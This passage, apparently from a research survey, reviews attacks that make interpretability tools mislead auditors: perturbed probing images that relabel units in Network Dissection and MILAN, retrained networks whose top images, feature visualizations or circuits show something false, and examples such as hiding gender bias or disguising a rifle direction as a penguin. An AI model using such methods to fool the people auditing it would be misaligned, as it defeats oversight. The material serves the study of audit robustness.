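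The number of active pixels stays at 100 in the toy example because Network Dissection's threshold is relative. Strong new responses to beds therefore push some responses to buses below it, including those in photographs that nobody altered. The relative threshold also explains why an attacker needs to alter so few images. If an attacker alters 4% of the images, those images contain eight times as many activation values as the top 0.5% that the method marks as active, so they could in principle fill the whole active set. With MILAN, the attacker only needs to get altered photographs into the unit's top 15 images.

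### Unit 191, from "bus" to "bed"

For the real unit 191, Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images (4%). The unit's IoU for "bus" was 0.15 on clean images. At ε = 2/255 it fell to 0.10, but the label was still "bus". At ε = 3/255 the label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

The false label therefore scored higher than the true label had on clean images, and its score was more than four times Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. An auditor who keeps only labels with a high IoU would keep the false label.

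Some target labels are harder to reach than others. Changing the same unit's label to "food" required ε = 5/255 and gave an IoU of only 0.11. The label of another unit, 482, changed from "pot" (IoU 0.07) to "stove" (IoU 0.10) at ε = 3/255. That change may have been easy because pots and stoves tend to appear in the same kitchens.

MILAN's description of unit 191 also changed from "buses" to "beds" at ε = 3/255, after Srivastava and colleagues altered 800 of 36,500 validation photographs, or about 2%. The attack needs concept masks, which MILAN doesn't require, so they derived the masks from a clean run of MILAN. They treated the region of each image where a "buses" unit was active as the location of a bus, and did the same for "beds" with a unit that already had that description. The attacker can therefore target only labels that some unit in the network already has, which is probably not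 very restrictive in a layer of 512 units.

### Results by layer and perturbation size

The larger Network Dissection experiment used the VGG-16 scene classifier and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In each case, the team altered less than 10% of the probing images. Most Broden concepts appear in less than 5% of the images, so altering every image that contains the original concept or the new one usually affects less than 10% of them.

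The table gives the percentage of tested units whose label changed to anything else (untargeted corruption) or to the one chosen label (targeted corruption).

| Layer | Untargeted, ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | Targeted, ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, block 1 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| VGG-16, block 2 | 4 | 22 | 39 | – | – | – |
| VGG-16, block 3 | 35 | 58 | 67 | 5 | 14 | 26 |
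| VGG-16, block 4 | 57 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| VGG-16, block 5 | 71 | 96 | 96 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 16 | 76 | 88 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 29 | 85 | 92 | 2 | 20 | 43 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 75 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 28 | 46 |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 3 | 23 | 32 |

Designed perturbations are far more effective than random noise at changing labels. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.02, about 5 brightness steps, to every image changed 6% of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer of VGG-16. A designed perturbation of at most 4 steps changed 96% of the tested labels while altering fewer than a tenth of the images.

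The paper's abstract states that the method can change the labels of more than 80% of units by altering less than 10% of the probing data. This holds for the deeper layers with untargeted corruption at 4/255. The paper also reports targeted success of more than 50% "in higher layers" at 6/255, but only one of the eight layers tested passes 50%. That layer's percentages are consistent with 29 successes among 51 units, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 70%.

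Untargeted corruption is easier in deeper layers, except at the start of VGG-16, where block 2 (reported only in the appendix) was much harder to change than block 1. Targeted corruption, where the attacker wants one specific false label, doesn't always get easier with depth. On ResNet-50 at 6/255, it worked better in stages 2 and 3 than in stage 4.

For MILAN, the team mainly reports the average similarity between the original and altered descriptions, measured by F1-BERT, and counts 0.642 or lower as a change. At ε = 4/255, the average was 0.89 in VGG-16's first block and 0.46 in its last. On ResNet-50, it fell from 0.63 in the first stage to 0.42 in the last. Random noise of 0.05 on every image left the average in VGG-16's last block at 0.74, so the designed perturbations again changed the descriptions much more. Larger perturbations didn't always change them further. In ResNet-50's last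 stage, the average was 0.41 at 2/255 and 0.44 at 6/255.

### Why small changes move a unit so far

A change of three brightness steps is tiny for any one pixel, but a deep unit combines many pixels. As a simplification, assume that a unit's response is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with all the weights equal in size. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the response increases the total in proportion to *n*, whereas the effects of moving each pixel by ε in a random direction mostly cancel, so the total typically changes only in proportion to √*n*. The designed perturbation therefore has √*n* times the typical effect of a random one.

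In VGG-16, one value in the activation map of a block 1 unit depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 numbers across the three colour channels, and the attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of about 9. One value in the last layer depends on a patch of 196 by 196 pixels, or about 115,000 numbers, and the advantage is a factor of about 340. Real units aren't weighted sums, since the network applies a nonlinear function after each layer, but the calculation shows why the attacker has a much larger advantage in deep layers. It also fits the ResNet-50 results, where even stage 1 draws on patches of about 35 by 35 pixels and 76% of its labels changed at 4/255.

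Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an explanation based on how networks store concepts. A layer with a few hundred dimensions often has to represent more concepts than that. It can do so by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Let *h* be the layer's activations, *v* the direction of each concept and *a* the strength with which each concept is present. Reading off concept *j* then gives

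$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The readout for one concept includes the summed interference from all the other concepts. This interference stays small in an ordinary photograph because few concepts are present, but an attacker can produce combinations that no photograph would contain. If 50 other concepts each overlap with "bed" by 0.1, and the perturbation activates each of them with a strength of 0.2, the readout for "bed" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 even though there is no bed in the picture.

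Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best possible attack from the overlaps. Gradient descent found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes apart, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of the layer just before the output in vision transformers trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Widening it from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between the class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The gain should have been much larger if overlap were the main cause of vulnerability. The researchers use this result to argue that vulnerability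 isn't just a side effect of a smaller network. But it also suggests that some other weakness, in earlier layers or of another kind, is enough for the attack to work. They describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability, but not necessary. Their main experiments also concern output classes, whereas the units in the labelling study lie inside the network.

### Objects, colours and textures

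Srivastava and colleagues also sorted their VGG-16 results by the kind of concept in the original label. Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes and materials, 100% of which changed under untargeted corruption. That figure can't hold at every perturbation size, because at 2/255 only 71% of labels changed in the last layer, where most labels name concepts of these four kinds.

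Colour should be harder to disguise than an object such as a bus, because a unit that detects red can work from a handful of pixels, and a shift of a few brightness steps leaves them red. A bus can't be recognised from so few pixels, so a bus unit has to combine many weak clues, each of which the attacker can alter slightly. But colour and texture labels are also concentrated in early layers, where units draw on small patches. The published results don't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the layer, so they don't show whether a colour unit in a deep layer would also be hard to relabel.

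*Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* describes a small experiment on a CLIP image encoder. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts such as "sphere" and "yellow" in each layer, then altered a photograph of a lemon until the model classified it as a tomato. In the last layer, the output of the probe for the lemon's oval shape fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose, while the "sphere" probe's output stayed the same in the first and middle layers. This agrees with the pattern by depth and may offer independent support for it. When the researchers altered a lemon to pass for a banana, the "yellow" probe's output didn't change in any layer, but this is weak evidence about colour because both fruits are yellow and the attack didn't need to change it. The researchers call the results preliminary and aren't sure that their probes measure the intended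 concepts.

The pattern matters for the auditor, who was looking for units that respond to skin colour. If such a unit is a simple colour detector in an early layer, its label is among the harder ones to corrupt. If it is a deep unit that responds to people with a certain skin colour, its label probably behaves more like an object label. The scenario Srivastava and colleagues describe is a plausible use of the method, but they didn't test either case, and none of their reported examples involves skin colour.

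### What counts as a changed label

As in the noise tests, any switch to another word counts as a success for Network Dissection, even one from "car" to "van", and the F1-BERT cut-off for MILAN lets through some harmless changes. The published successes include:

- "birds" to "human faces" (0.27)
- "top of a building" to "red and white colored objects" (0.38)
- "trees and flowers" to "green colored objects" (0.42)
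- "a table" to "body parts" (0.45)
- "plants" to "green grass" (0.49)

Birds are clearly different from human faces, but "green grass" is a narrower version of "plants", and "green colored objects" could fairly describe a unit that responds to trees and flowers. An auditor given either of these altered descriptions would still have a decent idea of what the unit does.

The targeted figures are a better guide to how often an attacker can make a label name a wholly different concept. At ε = 4/255 in VGG-16's last layer, 96% of labels changed in the untargeted test, and 49% changed to the attacker's chosen label in the targeted test. The other untargeted changes may have been just as misleading, but the percentages don't measure how far the new labels were from the old ones. Untargeted corruption may be enough for a developer with something to hide. If an auditor searches the labels for words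 such as "face" or "skin", the search will miss a unit labelled "lamp" even if the developer wanted "bed", though a change from "face" to "head" would not help the developer much.

Targeted corruption of MILAN worked for at most 40% of the VGG-16 units tested, and success depends on how many images the attacker alters. In the appendix, unit 191's new description becomes more similar to "beds" as the number of altered images grows, then much less similar once it passes 400. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that altering too many images also affects the unit's response to unrelated concepts. The drop seems to conflict with the example in the main text, where 800 altered images gave exactly "beds", unless the two runs used different settings. An attacker would have to tune the number for each unit, but could easily do so in private before handing over the images.

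The paper's main text and appendix also give different results for an attacker who lacks Broden's concept masks, as could happen if a company runs the labelling as a cloud service and keeps its masks secret. The attacker can then use the regions from a clean run, as with MILAN. The main text reports that this changes more than 60% of Network Dissection's labels in the higher layers at 6/255, while the appendix gives 46% for VGG-16's last layer and 14% for the block before it. The appendix figures are safer to use because they come with full results, and even a rate of 46% means that secret masks don't protect the labels.

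The formula treats one unit at a time, and the 10% budget covers the images for one original concept and one new one. The success rates therefore appear to come from a separate set of altered images for each unit, and they don't show that a single altered dataset can change 80% of a layer's labels. An auditor would normally use one dataset to label every unit. To hide 20 units, a developer would need perturbations that work for all 20 at once without giving strange labels to the rest. That might be possible, because the same small change can raise one unit's activation and lower another's, but the experiments don't establish it.

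The percentages also imply that the team tested between 43 and 51 VGG-16 units per layer in the main experiment, about a tenth of the last layer. Both networks are old convolutional models, and the team tested two labelling methods, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on the vision transformers and newer labelling tools that an auditor might use today.

### Labels from CLIP and from generated images

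As of late 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on labels from CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA or LINE, or on labels for sparse autoencoder directions in a vision model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites the attack but expresses only a hope that explanations covering a unit's whole range of activations are less susceptible. The vulnerability of these labels therefore has to be inferred from how the methods work and from attacks on related tools.

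Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect also depends on how the unit responds to the probing images. If an attacker alters photographs of beds so that unit 191 responds to them, CLIP will probably still score them as beds, because the perturbation wasn't designed to fool CLIP. The unit's activations would then match the word "bed" better than before. So the attack should in principle work on CLIP-Dissect too, which has no masks to keep secret from an attacker. The size of the perturbation needed is unknown.

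Pipelines that generate their own images should be harder to steer towards a chosen label. If altered photographs made Describe-and-Dissect propose "beds" for unit 191, its image generator would produce pictures of ordinary beds, and the unit wouldn't respond to them. But all of its candidate labels come from captions of the unit's most activating images. If altered photographs replace the buses among those images, "buses" may never be a candidate, and the method would then have to choose the least bad of five wrong labels. MAIA and LINE can propose new concepts based on the unit's responses, so they have a better chance of finding buses.

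A related family of methods has been known to be vulnerable for longer. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from example images of a concept, such as stripes. It finds a direction in a layer that separates them from other images, then measures how much that direction contributes to a class such as "zebra". *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) perturbed the striped examples. Every layer it shows for InceptionV1, another convolutional network, was sensitive to stripes before the attack, and none were afterwards. The same approach changed faceted feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that use example pictures to show one aspect of what a unit responds to. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presents another attack on TCAV. These results show that altering example images can corrupt concept-based tools in general, but they don't measure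 how often this succeeds against unit labels.

### Sparse autoencoder directions

The closest test of sparse autoencoders was on language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tried to switch individual directions on or off by replacing or appending one token (a word or piece of a word) in a short text. They succeeded with more than 60% of the directions they selected, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch one off. They also switched off directions with clear published labels in texts that had strongly activated them.

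This is close to what an attacker would need to do to remove a direction's true label, but the team didn't run a labelling method on the altered texts, so it's unknown how many labels would have changed. One altered token is also easier to spot than a brightness shift of 1%. However, the changes had little effect on how the language model represented the texts' general subject. Probes that read the subject from the model's activations missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before.

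Two further results resemble those for vision models. When Li and colleagues swapped a word for a synonym, the set of active directions changed by about 30%, but none of the selected directions switched on or off, as they had under deliberate attack. In deeper layers, the set of active directions was easier to disturb but harder to match to a chosen text. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last stage of ResNet-50. Li and colleagues suggest that deep layers spread concepts more widely, so a small change easily disturbs them but can't control them precisely.

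The only experiment on vision models is exploratory. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP encoder on 10,000 images before and after an attack with ε = 0.02. They first tested whether the autoencoder filters out the attack by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model classified none of the attacked images correctly with its original activations, 1% to 2% with reconstructions in early and middle layers, and 11% with reconstructions in the last layer. The autoencoder therefore preserves nearly all of the attack's effect. However, the perturbations were designed to change the predicted class, and the team didn't label any features from the altered images.

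*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the same concern about interpretable networks that replace parts of a model. It acknowledges that its findings could in principle help someone produce a misleading interpretation.

### Images that mislead the labelling model

The attacks described so far change how the unit responds to an image. Newer tools also rely on a captioning model, a vision-language model or CLIP to interpret the images, and an attacker can target that model instead. For example, the unit would respond to a photograph of a bus as usual, but the captioning model would describe a bed.

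Attacks of this sort exist, though nobody seems to have used them to corrupt unit labels. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made captioning models produce a caption of the attacker's choice in 94% to 96% of cases by changing 7 of the 577 patches into which the model divides an image. The same change works on any image, so an attacker could reuse it across thousands of photographs. But it is concentrated in a few patches, so a person looking through the images might notice it.

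Faint changes spread over a whole image can disturb a model's description much more easily than they can replace it with one the attacker chose. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared the answers of four open vision-language models on clean and altered images, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. The perturbation disturbed 66% of the 6,615 answers, but content related to the attacker's chosen phrase appeared in only 0.8%, and the exact phrase appeared in 2 answers. This gap is far wider than the one between untargeted and targeted corruption of unit labels, probably because the task was harder. Liu and Lao wanted a particular phrase, such as a web address, and they passed their perturbation through a second model that erased some of its detail. An attacker who only needs the word "bed" might do better.

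One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave the same answers on altered images in all 2,205 trials. Describe-and-Dissect uses a captioning model from the same family, but the BLIP-2 result is weak evidence that its captions are safe. Liu and Lao can't say why BLIP-2 was unaffected, and one cause they suggest is in the attack itself.

Attackers don't need a copy of the labelling model. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested perturbations designed on a ResNet-50 by asking commercial models to caption the altered images. An older attack method changed the captions in 36% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 19% for Gemini. The best of the new variants reached 84% on Grok, where some captions had nothing to do with the picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 among its targets, reports that perturbations transfer less well to closed commercial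 models than to open ones unless the attacker designs them on several models. Both studies tested attacks meant to make a caption wrong, which is enough to spoil a label but doesn't let the attacker choose the new one.

A labelling tool that uses CLIP to locate a concept has a similar weakness. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, altered images so that CLIP's heatmap, which shows how well each patch matches a word, highlighted the wrong place while the predicted class stayed the same. In one example, the heatmap for a bench shifted towards the ground. The regions highlighted before and after the alteration had an IoU of 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. Most of the highlighted area on Flickr30k therefore did not change.

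A developer could combine the two approaches by altering a photograph so that the unit responds to it and the captioning model misdescribes it. Testing the unit on generated images would reveal part of this manipulation, since the developer cannot alter them. But MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both begin with the unit's top images from a dataset, and if the captioning model misdescribes those, they will start with the wrong candidate labels.

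## How an altered network misleads about its units

Explanations of a network's units can mislead even with clean photographs if the developer has altered the network itself. In the experiments described here, researchers retrained or rewired an image classifier so that the pictures meant to explain its units show something else, while the classifier sorts photographs about as well as before. The photographs are genuine, and the interpretability tool works as designed.

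### A false explanation or a changed unit

Suppose a unit responded to peacocks before retraining, and an auditor now finds that its top images show goldfish. The label "goldfish" is wrong if the unit still responds to peacocks in general but a handful of goldfish photographs now rank above them. If retraining has turned the unit into a goldfish detector, the label is correct, and the auditor should ask which other part of the network now handles peacocks.

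Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) use the same criterion in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the picture for a unit without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. To discredit a method, one must therefore show both that the picture changed and that the unit's behaviour did not. Researchers have used two measures to check whether the behaviour changed.

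Kendall's tau compares how a unit ranks a set of images before and after the change. If *C* is the number of image pairs that keep their order and *D* the number that swap, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, so at a τ of 0.5, three quarters of the pairs keep their order.

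The other measure is AUROC, which stays near 1 for "peacock" as long as the unit still picks out peacocks.

Kendall's τ and AUROC can give opposite results. Suppose a unit ranks 10,000 photographs and puts the only 10 that show peacocks first. If retraining moves those 10 to the bottom and leaves the rest in order, only 99,900 (10 × 9,990) of the almost 50 million pairs swap. Kendall's τ is still 0.996, but the AUROC for "peacock" drops from 1 to 0. If retraining instead keeps the peacocks on top and shuffles the other 9,990 photographs, the AUROC stays at 1 and τ falls to about 0. AUROC is the more relevant measure for a one-word label, but it only works for a concept that someone has thought to test. None of the studies below reports both measures.

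### Replacing the top images of a whole layer

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They retrained it so that the training photographs that had activated each channel most strongly no longer ranked highest, while the network's outputs stayed close to the originals. They did this for all channels in a layer at once, repeating it for each of the five convolutional layers.

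In the fifth layer, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.2%, but the top images in the published examples changed thoroughly. One channel's top images went from mosques, a stupa, a teapot and a cocktail shaker to binoculars, a tripod, a soap dispenser, a beer bottle and a mortarboard. Channel 170's went from four peacocks and a bell pepper to green snakes, a tree frog and a police van. Channel 9's went from mostly terriers to mostly barrels.

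The stable accuracy is weak evidence that any one unit kept its function, because accuracy dropped by only 0.2 percentage points when the team deleted a channel outright.

Kendall's tau (τ) is more informative. It averaged 0.53 in the fifth layer after the attack, compared with 0.97 after ordinary retraining. This means that nearly a quarter of image pairs changed order under the attack, compared with fewer than 2% under ordinary retraining. Moving ten photographs per channel from the top to the bottom of a large collection would leave τ very close to 1, so the attack must also have reordered many other images.

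The average also covers very different cases. The terrier channel had a τ of 0.07, so its new ranking was almost unrelated to its old one. The unit seems to have changed, and a new label for it might well be true. The mosque and peacock channels had values of 0.58 and 0.64, which Nanfack and colleagues take to mean that only a subset of images, including the original top ones, moved in rank. Even if they are right, the images that moved could be exactly the peacocks. An AUROC for peacocks would have settled whether "peacock" still fits channel 170.

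Photographs from outside the training set give some further evidence on whether the retraining hid only particular training images. If it did, other photographs of the same things should still rank highest. The preprint of the same title (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) shows the top five validation images for ten randomly chosen channels. Every channel lost at least one of its original five, and in most a different image ranked first. But all five changed only in channels where τ was low and the subject matter had shifted a lot. In the other channels, an auditor using their own photographs would still have seen some of the original top images.

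#### Goldfish everywhere

In a second experiment, the team chose 100 photographs of goldfish and pushed them up the rankings of every channel in the fifth layer. Accuracy was 56.3% afterwards, and τ averaged 0.65. Channel 43 had responded most to a daisy, corn and several dogs. Five of its top six images now showed goldfish and the other showed a wig, although its τ was 0.74. Of ten randomly sampled channels in the preprint, eight had a goldfish among their top five images and six had mostly goldfish.

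Goldfish ranked at the top among validation photographs about as often as among training photographs. So these channels do respond strongly to goldfish, including goldfish in photographs not used for the retraining. "Goldfish" is a true but badly incomplete description of such a unit, since the fairly high τ suggests that much of the old behaviour survives below the top few images. An auditor who saw goldfish in channel after channel would surely become suspicious, but still wouldn't know what the layer does.

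#### Whether the old function moved

Someone who searches a network's labels for "peacock" needs only one unit with that label. If the retraining had merely swapped the roles of two channels, the search would still succeed. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem and found little sign of it. They used CLIP to compare each channel's original top images with the new top images of all the other channels. On average, the closest match was slightly worse than the closest match among the other channels' original top images.

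The hardest case the team found was channel 193, whose original top images resembled the new top images of channel 163. But channel 90 already resembled channel 193 in the original network, so this may be ordinary redundancy. The team concedes that its measures could miss some cases, because confirming that nothing moved would require inspecting every channel.

#### Why the outputs hardly change

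Keeping a network's outputs fixed only loosely constrains its hidden units, because many settings of the weights give nearly the same class scores for every photograph but can differ in what each unit does. The constraint is tighter near the input. In AlexNet's first layer, τ was 0.68 and the new top images looked much like the old ones. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is because the first layers have few or no earlier weights to adjust and must pass on the colours and edges that all later layers need. When Srivastava and colleagues altered images instead, they also mostly found early layers harder to corrupt, though for a different reason.

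Networks other than AlexNet are also vulnerable. The same attack on a late layer of EfficientNet, a more modern convolutional network, gave a τ of 0.50, and the team reports similar findings for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

### Making units look less gender-biased

The third experiment by Nanfack and colleagues comes closest to a real audit. A developer wants to release a model that performs well but treats men and women differently. A regulator inspects the units' top images for signs of bias, but has no gender annotations to test the model's outputs directly. The developer has such annotations and uses them to retrain the model before the inspection.

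The team chose 200 units in AlexNet's next-to-last layer whose MILAN descriptions contained words such as "faces", "skin" or "people". They tested the retrained network on part of a collection of about 14,000 annotated photographs of people. They measured how fair a unit looks by the balance of its top images, which is the number from the smaller gender group divided by the number from the larger. For example, a unit with 6 women and 24 men among its top 30 images would have a balance of 0.25. After the retraining, fewer units had a low balance and more had a high one. For unit 800, the balance nearly doubled.

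The model's outputs stayed about as unfair as before. Accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.6%. The table shows two gaps between the gender groups, in percentage points.

| Class | Gap in how often the model predicts the class, before → after | Gap in how often it recognises true members, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 → 3.14 | 76.92 → 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 → 1.90 | 12.34 → 12.34 |
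| Scuba diver | 0.28 → 0.24 | 5.26 → 5.26 |

Nanfack and colleagues describe these as relative differences of at most 1% and 4%, but those figures are correct only as percentage points. In relative terms, the first gap for bridegrooms shrank by 29%. But the large gap for baseball players barely changed, and its two values are consistent with the model's prediction changing on one photograph out of 26.

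The altered units really did become less sensitive to gender. The team also compared each unit's whole range of responses to men with its range of responses to women, using photographs held back from the retraining. The difference fell sharply, most of all for the units that had been most biased. A regulator could correctly report this and still be wrong to conclude that the model is fair. The layer has 4,096 units, and the remaining 3,896 may carry enough information about gender to keep the outputs as they were. The team didn't trace the source of the disparity that remained.

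This may be the most awkward result for an auditor, because testing whether each label is true of its unit would not reveal it.

### Visualizations that have nothing to do with photographs

The experiments on top images barely changed feature visualizations. One channel's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top images were goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues hadn't tried to attack the visualizations, so they warn against concluding that visualizations are harder to corrupt than top images.

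Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualizations misrepresented what the units respond to. Their attacks exploit the fact that a visualization never looks like a photograph. It starts as noise and ends as an unnatural pattern, and a small classifier could tell images produced during this process from real photographs with 99.5% accuracy. Parts added to a network can therefore make a unit respond one way to photographs and another way to visualizations.

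With such parts added to InceptionV1, a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could produce a visualization of a donut. Applied to the whole final layer, the method gave every unit the visualization of another unit 100 places away. It could also make a unit's visualization show a chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier occasionally made mistakes.

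A second method needs no classifier. Visualizations activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds parts that take effect only when a response exceeds the normal range. It made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

These are the clearest cases of a false explanation, because the researchers left the original computation in place and checked that behaviour on photographs stayed the same. On 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet classes, the first method left 99.5% of predictions unchanged and the second left all of them unchanged. On 5,878 photographs of things outside those classes, the figures were 98.6% and 100%. The methods also worked on networks trained to resist adversarial images. The same classifier still recognised 99% of inputs correctly, but the second method had to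 alter these networks' behaviour on some photographs, because a few photographs activated units more strongly than the visualizations did.

The drawback for a dishonest developer is that an auditor who knows what a standard ResNet-50 looks like could notice the network's extra parts.

#### The rifle and the penguin

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024; last revised January 2026) removed that drawback with a method that changes only the values of existing weights. Feature visualization starts from noise and optimizes towards an image that strongly activates the unit, passing through inputs unlike photographs. The method changes the unit's response along this path so that the optimization ends at an image the researchers chose, while the unit's response to photographs stays roughly the same.

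The researchers' main example is a weapon detector built on a CLIP image encoder. They first trained the detector to misclassify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor then splits the model's activations into directions, looks at a visualization of each, and checks which directions drive which decisions. Without further alteration, this audit would reveal that a direction whose visualization clearly shows an assault rifle pushes the model towards "no weapon". After the alteration, the same direction's visualization shows a gentoo penguin.

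| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the direction for "assault rifle" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the direction for "gentoo penguin" | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the visualization to the chosen penguin photograph | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The direction still separates rifles from everything else, so "penguin" is a false explanation. A penguin photograph now outranks a random other photograph 62% of the time instead of 50%, but that change is too small to justify the label. The real images that activate the direction most strongly also stayed largely the same, which offers one way to detect the attack.

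An AUROC of 1.00 does not prove that the rest of the network is unchanged. The researchers also altered the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 so that its visualization resembled a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. In the version they chose, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1% and the AUROC for wolf spiders stayed at 1.00. In harsher versions, accuracy fell to 52% and then 22%, yet the AUROC was still 0.99 and 0.97. Wolf spider is also an easy case because it is an output unit, and any method that preserves the classifier's answers will tend to preserve its output units too. The rifle result is more informative because the rifle direction lies inside the network.

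The researchers repeated the attack on the first ten outputs of the same network, from tench to ostrich. Every visualization moved towards the Dalmatian while the AUROC for the true class stayed at 0.99 or above, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of unit. The altered visualizations contained the dog's eyes, its spotted coat and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. In a vision transformer, the visualization for "broccoli" came to match the words "sea lions" better, but its CLIP similarity to the chosen photograph did not increase. A partial likeness may still be enough to deceive an auditor who only wants to name the picture.

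Larger networks lose less accuracy when they are altered to deceive. The researchers attacked 16 versions of a small-image classifier that differed in depth and width. The four narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the four widest lost between 2 and 5. A wide network apparently has enough spare capacity to store a picture and still perform its normal function.

### Changing both kinds of picture at once

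An auditor could compare a unit's top images with its visualization and become suspicious if they don't match. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, showed that retraining can change both together. After their ProxPulse attack, most channels in a layer of AlexNet shared the same few top images and had almost the same visualization.

The table puts their results next to those for top images alone. The last column follows from τ.

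| Network and layer | What the retraining replaced | Accuracy afterwards | Kendall's τ | Image pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Nothing (ordinary retraining) | 56.5% | 0.97 | 98% |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Top images | 56.2% | 0.53 | 77% |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Top images, with goldfish | 56.3% | 0.65 | 83% |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Top images and visualizations | 56.0% | 0.75 | 87% |
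| AlexNet, layer 4 | Top images | 56.2% | 0.55 | 77% |
| AlexNet, layer 4 | Top images and visualizations | 55.7% | −0.28 | 36% |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | Top images and visualizations | 79.6% | −0.38 | 31% |

In AlexNet's fifth layer, ProxPulse changed more pictures and disturbed the rankings less than the earlier attack did. The units there probably kept much of their function, so their new pictures are largely misleading. In the fourth layer, however, τ is −0.28, so an average channel now tends to respond more to images it used to respond to less. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky accept that the behaviour of these channels has probably changed. The old labels may no longer fit them, and one can't call the new pictures false without further tests. The same is true of the ResNet-50 layer.

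Accuracy survives even though the channels of a whole layer rank images very differently from before. One possible reason is that the layer as a whole still carries much of the same information in another form, and the later layers, which the retraining can also adjust, have adapted to it.

Bareeva and colleagues criticise ProxPulse on these grounds, arguing that it preserves the network's outputs but not necessarily its internal workings. Their comparison doesn't quite support this. When they ran ProxPulse on the wolf spider output, accuracy fell to 69% with one setting and 59% with another, but the AUROC for wolf spiders remained 1.00 both times. As with their own attack, an output unit is poorly suited to showing the difference. The negative values of τ in hidden layers support their criticism much better.

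#### Circuits

Some researchers explain a unit by its circuit, a small set of earlier channels and connections that account for its responses. The method that Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky examined scores each earlier filter by its contribution to the unit and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They expected ProxPulse to disrupt the circuits too, but it mostly didn't. In the circuit for one fifth-layer unit, at least half of the displayed channels in each earlier layer were the same as before. Pruning the weaker connections brought back something like the unit's original visualization.

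They then designed a separate attack, CircuitBreaker, with the opposite aim. It leaves the unit's own visualization roughly unchanged but alters which earlier channels seem to matter. They tried it on ten units in each of three AlexNet layers, one unit at a time. Accuracy hardly changed, but the new ranking of earlier channels was only weakly related to the old one. When they attacked 30 circuits in a single network, accuracy fell to 55.8% and the rankings changed less. In one of the two circuits they show from that test, the channels were nearly the same as before.

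The new circuits may describe the altered network correctly. At moderate levels of pruning, they reproduced the unit's responses about as well as the original circuits did, and the altered network may compute the same thing in a different way. The researchers treat the result as evidence that such explanations are neither unique nor stable, which is a weaker claim than that they are wrong.

### From pictures to text labels

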